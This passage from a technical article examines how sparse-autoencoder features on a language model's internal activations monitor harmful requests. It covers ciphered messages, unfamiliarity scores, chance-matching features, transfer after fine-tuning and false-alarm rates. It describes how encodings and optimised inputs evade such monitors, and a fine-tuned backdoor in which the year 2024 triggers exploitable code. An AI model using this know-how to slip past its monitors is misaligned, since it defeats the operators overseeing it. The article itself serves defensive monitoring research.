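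Explained variance also doesn't measure which information the reconstruction keeps. If harmfulness accounts for 2% of the variance in an activation, an SAE that explains 72% of the variance could lose all the information about harmfulness, while one that explains 46% could keep it. A better check is to compare a probe on the activations with a probe on the reconstructions, as Smith and colleagues did for unfamiliar prompts.

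The add-on in the table is a second SAE with 1,024 features, which Koriagin and colleagues trained only on the first SAE's errors. Adding its output to the first SAE's reconstruction recovered much of the loss and hardly affected general text. Fine-tuning the original SAE on the United Nations debates gave a higher score on those debates (0.850) but reduced explained variance on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

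An operator could train an add-on for ROT13 in the same way. It should recover content that the main SAE loses. But because its training data would contain no plain text, its features would probably be specific to ROT13 and do little for a new cipher.

Another option is to search the error itself. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that, on clinical text, general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B left more linearly predictable structure in their error than SAEs trained on clinical text did. Features could therefore have captured more of that error. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on this kind of error, and their experiment may be worth repeating on ciphered text.

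### A warning that the text is unfamiliar

The SAE can also help to detect text that it handles badly. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model and its SAEs on children's stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features fired in one layer. They combined the number and rarity of active features with the reconstruction error in an "energy score":

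F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

Here s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, z_i is the value of feature i and p_i is the share of training examples on which that feature fires. Rare features raise the score more than common ones. With natural logarithms, a feature that fires on one example in 1,000 adds 6.9 times its value, while one that fires on one in ten adds 2.2 times.

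A high score can mean that the model, not just the SAE, is processing the input poorly. When Suresh and colleagues added typos to 5% of the words in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. More features also fired as the number of typos increased. Either problem is a reason to distrust a monitoring feature that doesn't fire.

Like a perplexity filter, though, the score measures how unfamiliar a message is rather than how harmful it is, so a high score is a reason to decode the message but not to block it. The score also works only with an SAE whose number of active features varies from token to token, since a TopK SAE uses the same number for every token.

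### Features that match a concept by chance

As noted earlier, a search of a large dictionary can turn up features that match a concept only by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether standard measures of SAE quality can tell a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one of three restrictions:

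- A frozen decoder keeps the random feature directions that it starts with.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so chance largely decides which texts activate each feature.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on the accuracy of feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), classifying text with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

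The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because a direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a new, learned direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The fully frozen versions are more worrying. In one comparison of single-feature classification, where guessing gives 0.50, the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70 and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

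They also tested SAEs on synthetic data. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four recovered almost exclusively the most common directions, so an SAE may lack a feature for a rare kind of harm. The percentages may not apply to real concepts, which are correlated, unlike these directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

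A feature that matches a concept by chance can still work as an alarm on text that resembles the test set. But there is no reason to expect it to work in a new encoding, because nothing ties it to the concept. Before trusting a feature, an operator could repeat the whole search in a frozen dictionary. If the best feature there does equally well on ciphered requests, the original feature's score is not evidence that it represents harm.

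### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A statistical method called knockoffs offers a more formal check. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to SAE features. For each feature, the method creates an artificial variable, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label beyond what those features already provide. A classifier then receives all the features and all the knockoffs. Each feature's score is

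W = |β| − |β̃|

where β is the classifier's weight on the feature and β̃ is its weight on the knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features scoring −t or less therefore gives an estimate of how many of those scoring t or more are useless. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

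where q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar set q to 10% and tested 512 features from an SAE for Pythia-70M on film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method set t at 0.158 and kept 129 features. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or less, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised it above 10%.

A feature can fail the test because it duplicates information in another feature, so Enkhbayar goes too far in treating the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that copy the joint distribution of the features, but Enkhbayar approximated this with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a poor fit for a feature that is zero on most texts. The 512 candidates were the most active of 32,768 features, so the selection would probably have dropped a feature for a rare kind of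 harm before the test began.

Retesting the chosen features on new texts requires fewer assumptions. Neither method can correct a dataset like CIFR's, in which a feature for ciphers is genuinely associated with the label and would pass both checks.

### When the model changes after SAE training

Developers often fine-tune a model after someone has trained an SAE on it. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs for the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B also worked well on the chat versions, but those for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did not. Even the SAEs that transferred well failed on unusually large activations, such as those at the marker that opens a text. These were less than 1% of activations, but a monitor that takes the maximum over all tokens should probably exclude them.

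*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extended the comparison to models with more specialised training.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics | Gemma 2B (first version), fine-tuned for chat and then Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to the base model's activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Explained variance on the base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
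| Explained variance on the fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Average correlation of a feature's values in the two models | 0.958 | 0.39 |

A negative explained variance means that the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average. About 10% of the sampled Gemma features still kept a correlation above 0.8. The similarity between the two models' activations is easy to compute and predicted which SAE would transfer, but two models are too few to establish it as a reliable warning sign. The test also used only one layer per model and general text instead of ciphers.

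Compressing a model can stop features from firing even when the SAE still reconstructs the model's activations well. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studied pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Removing the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B reduced the explained variance of a public SAE only from 0.989 to 0.923, but the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Removing the same share with a different pruning method, Wanda, left an average of 11.0 features active. An operator who checked only reconstruction might not notice that an alarm feature had stopped firing.

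Training a new SAE may not improve detection, even if the new SAE reconstructs activations more accurately. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models reconstructed activations more accurately than SAEs for base models but were far worse at detecting machine-written text. The models differed as well as the SAEs, so the result doesn't show why detection was worse.

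*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains how this can happen using a simplified autoencoder without a sparsity rule. Suppose one feature measures harm, as 0 or 1, and another measures message length, from 0 to 3. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees produces two new features:

(length + harm)/√2 and (length − harm)/√2

The reconstruction is exactly the same as before. But on the first new feature, a long harmless message scores 2.12 and a short harmful one scores 0.71, so any threshold that catches the harmful message also flags the harmless one. The second feature doesn't separate harm from length either. A probe that uses both features can still recover harm by subtracting one from the other. Good reconstruction therefore can't rule out that retraining an SAE rotates its features in this way, though the argument doesn't prove that it does. Operators should retest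 the alarm itself after every model update, using a stored set of plain and encoded messages.

### Looking at the change itself

Another approach is to look for what fine-tuning added. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. A crosscoder received the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, while a difference SAE received only the fine-tuned activations minus the original ones. Kumar had fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small research model, to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The model wrote database code that an attacker could exploit if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but was supposed to write safe code if the year was 2023.

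Kumar scored each feature on how well it picked out prompts with the trigger, multiplying its F1 score by one minus its false positive rate. In the main layer tested, the best difference SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 was the maximum possible. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger, but Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts with its highest values, or 125 prompts. Even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the triggers. With no false alarms, its F1 score would be

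2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The feature's 125 highest values therefore all came from prompts with the trigger, but the result doesn't show whether a lower threshold would have caught the other 375 prompts with the trigger without false alarms.

The comparison may also be unfair to crosscoders. Kumar used an L1 penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) had shown that this penalty distorts crosscoders and that a different sparsity rule improves them, as Kumar acknowledges. Kumar also trained on 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used at least 100 million.

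A company that offers fine-tuning has a customer's model from before and after fine-tuning, so it could use a difference SAE to look for the kind of cipher training in CIFR. Like the CIFR probe, the difference SAE would need testing on harmless ciphered messages. Running both models on every message would also roughly double the compute, so the method is better suited to occasional audits.

### Deliberate evasion

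*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that inputs optimised against monitors on internal activations, including SAE-based monitors, can defeat them. More recently, Suresh and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) stood out as unfamiliar in SAE measurements. The researchers then used the SAE to find the directions that made the model vulnerable, and fine-tuned the model to resist the attacks. They reported no loss of general reasoning ability.

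This defence is promising because it makes the model itself harder to exploit, so protection doesn't depend entirely on an alarm. But jailbreaks aimed at a model's refusals are easier to detect than inputs aimed at the detector, so an operator who relies on the energy score should also test it against people who know how it works.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 1%, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. The table shows how this share changes, with detection still at 95%.

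| Harmful requests | False positive rate | Real alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |

Raising detection to 100% would add only five real alarms to the first row, so reducing false alarms would help reviewers much more. Researchers would need to test about 30,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%.

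The last row could apply to encoded messages if harmful requests are much more common in them than in plain text. A monitor that checks only encoded messages would then be practical at a false positive rate that is unworkable for all traffic. But its false positive rate has to stay that low on encoded text. If the monitor flags 20% of harmless ciphered messages because it partly responds to the cipher, the share of alarms that are real falls from 49% to under 5%.

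A second check on flagged messages also helps. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms in the first row and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 real and 100 false alarms remain. This assumes the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Why five features can miss the same message

The same assumption is behind the idea of combining features. Suppose an alarm sounds if any of five features fires, and each misses 30% of harmful messages. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a message is

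0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243

or 0.24%. If each feature also has an independent false positive rate of 1%, at least one fires on 4.9% of harmless messages.

An unfamiliar encoding can make all five features fail together. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful messages, 900 in plain text and 100 in a cipher in which none of the features detects harm. Each feature misses 200 of the plain messages and all 100 ciphered ones, so its overall miss rate is still 30%. If the misses on plain text are independent, all five features miss the same plain message about once in 2,000, so about 0.5 such misses are expected among the 900. The combined alarm therefore misses about 100 messages, nearly all of them ciphered, instead of the two or three expected if all misses were independent. If an attacker uses only that cipher, the combined alarm misses every message.

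The five features are likely to fail together because they depend on the same model and SAE. All five can fail if the model can't read the cipher, if it finishes decoding only after the SAE's layer, or if the SAE reconstructs ciphered text badly.

A linear probe, a monitor at another layer and a check on the model's written reasoning could each address a different one of these problems, but a sixth feature from the same dictionary would not solve any of them. Operators should measure the combined system's failure rate separately for each encoding, because an average over mostly plain messages can hide a cipher for which every part of the system fails.
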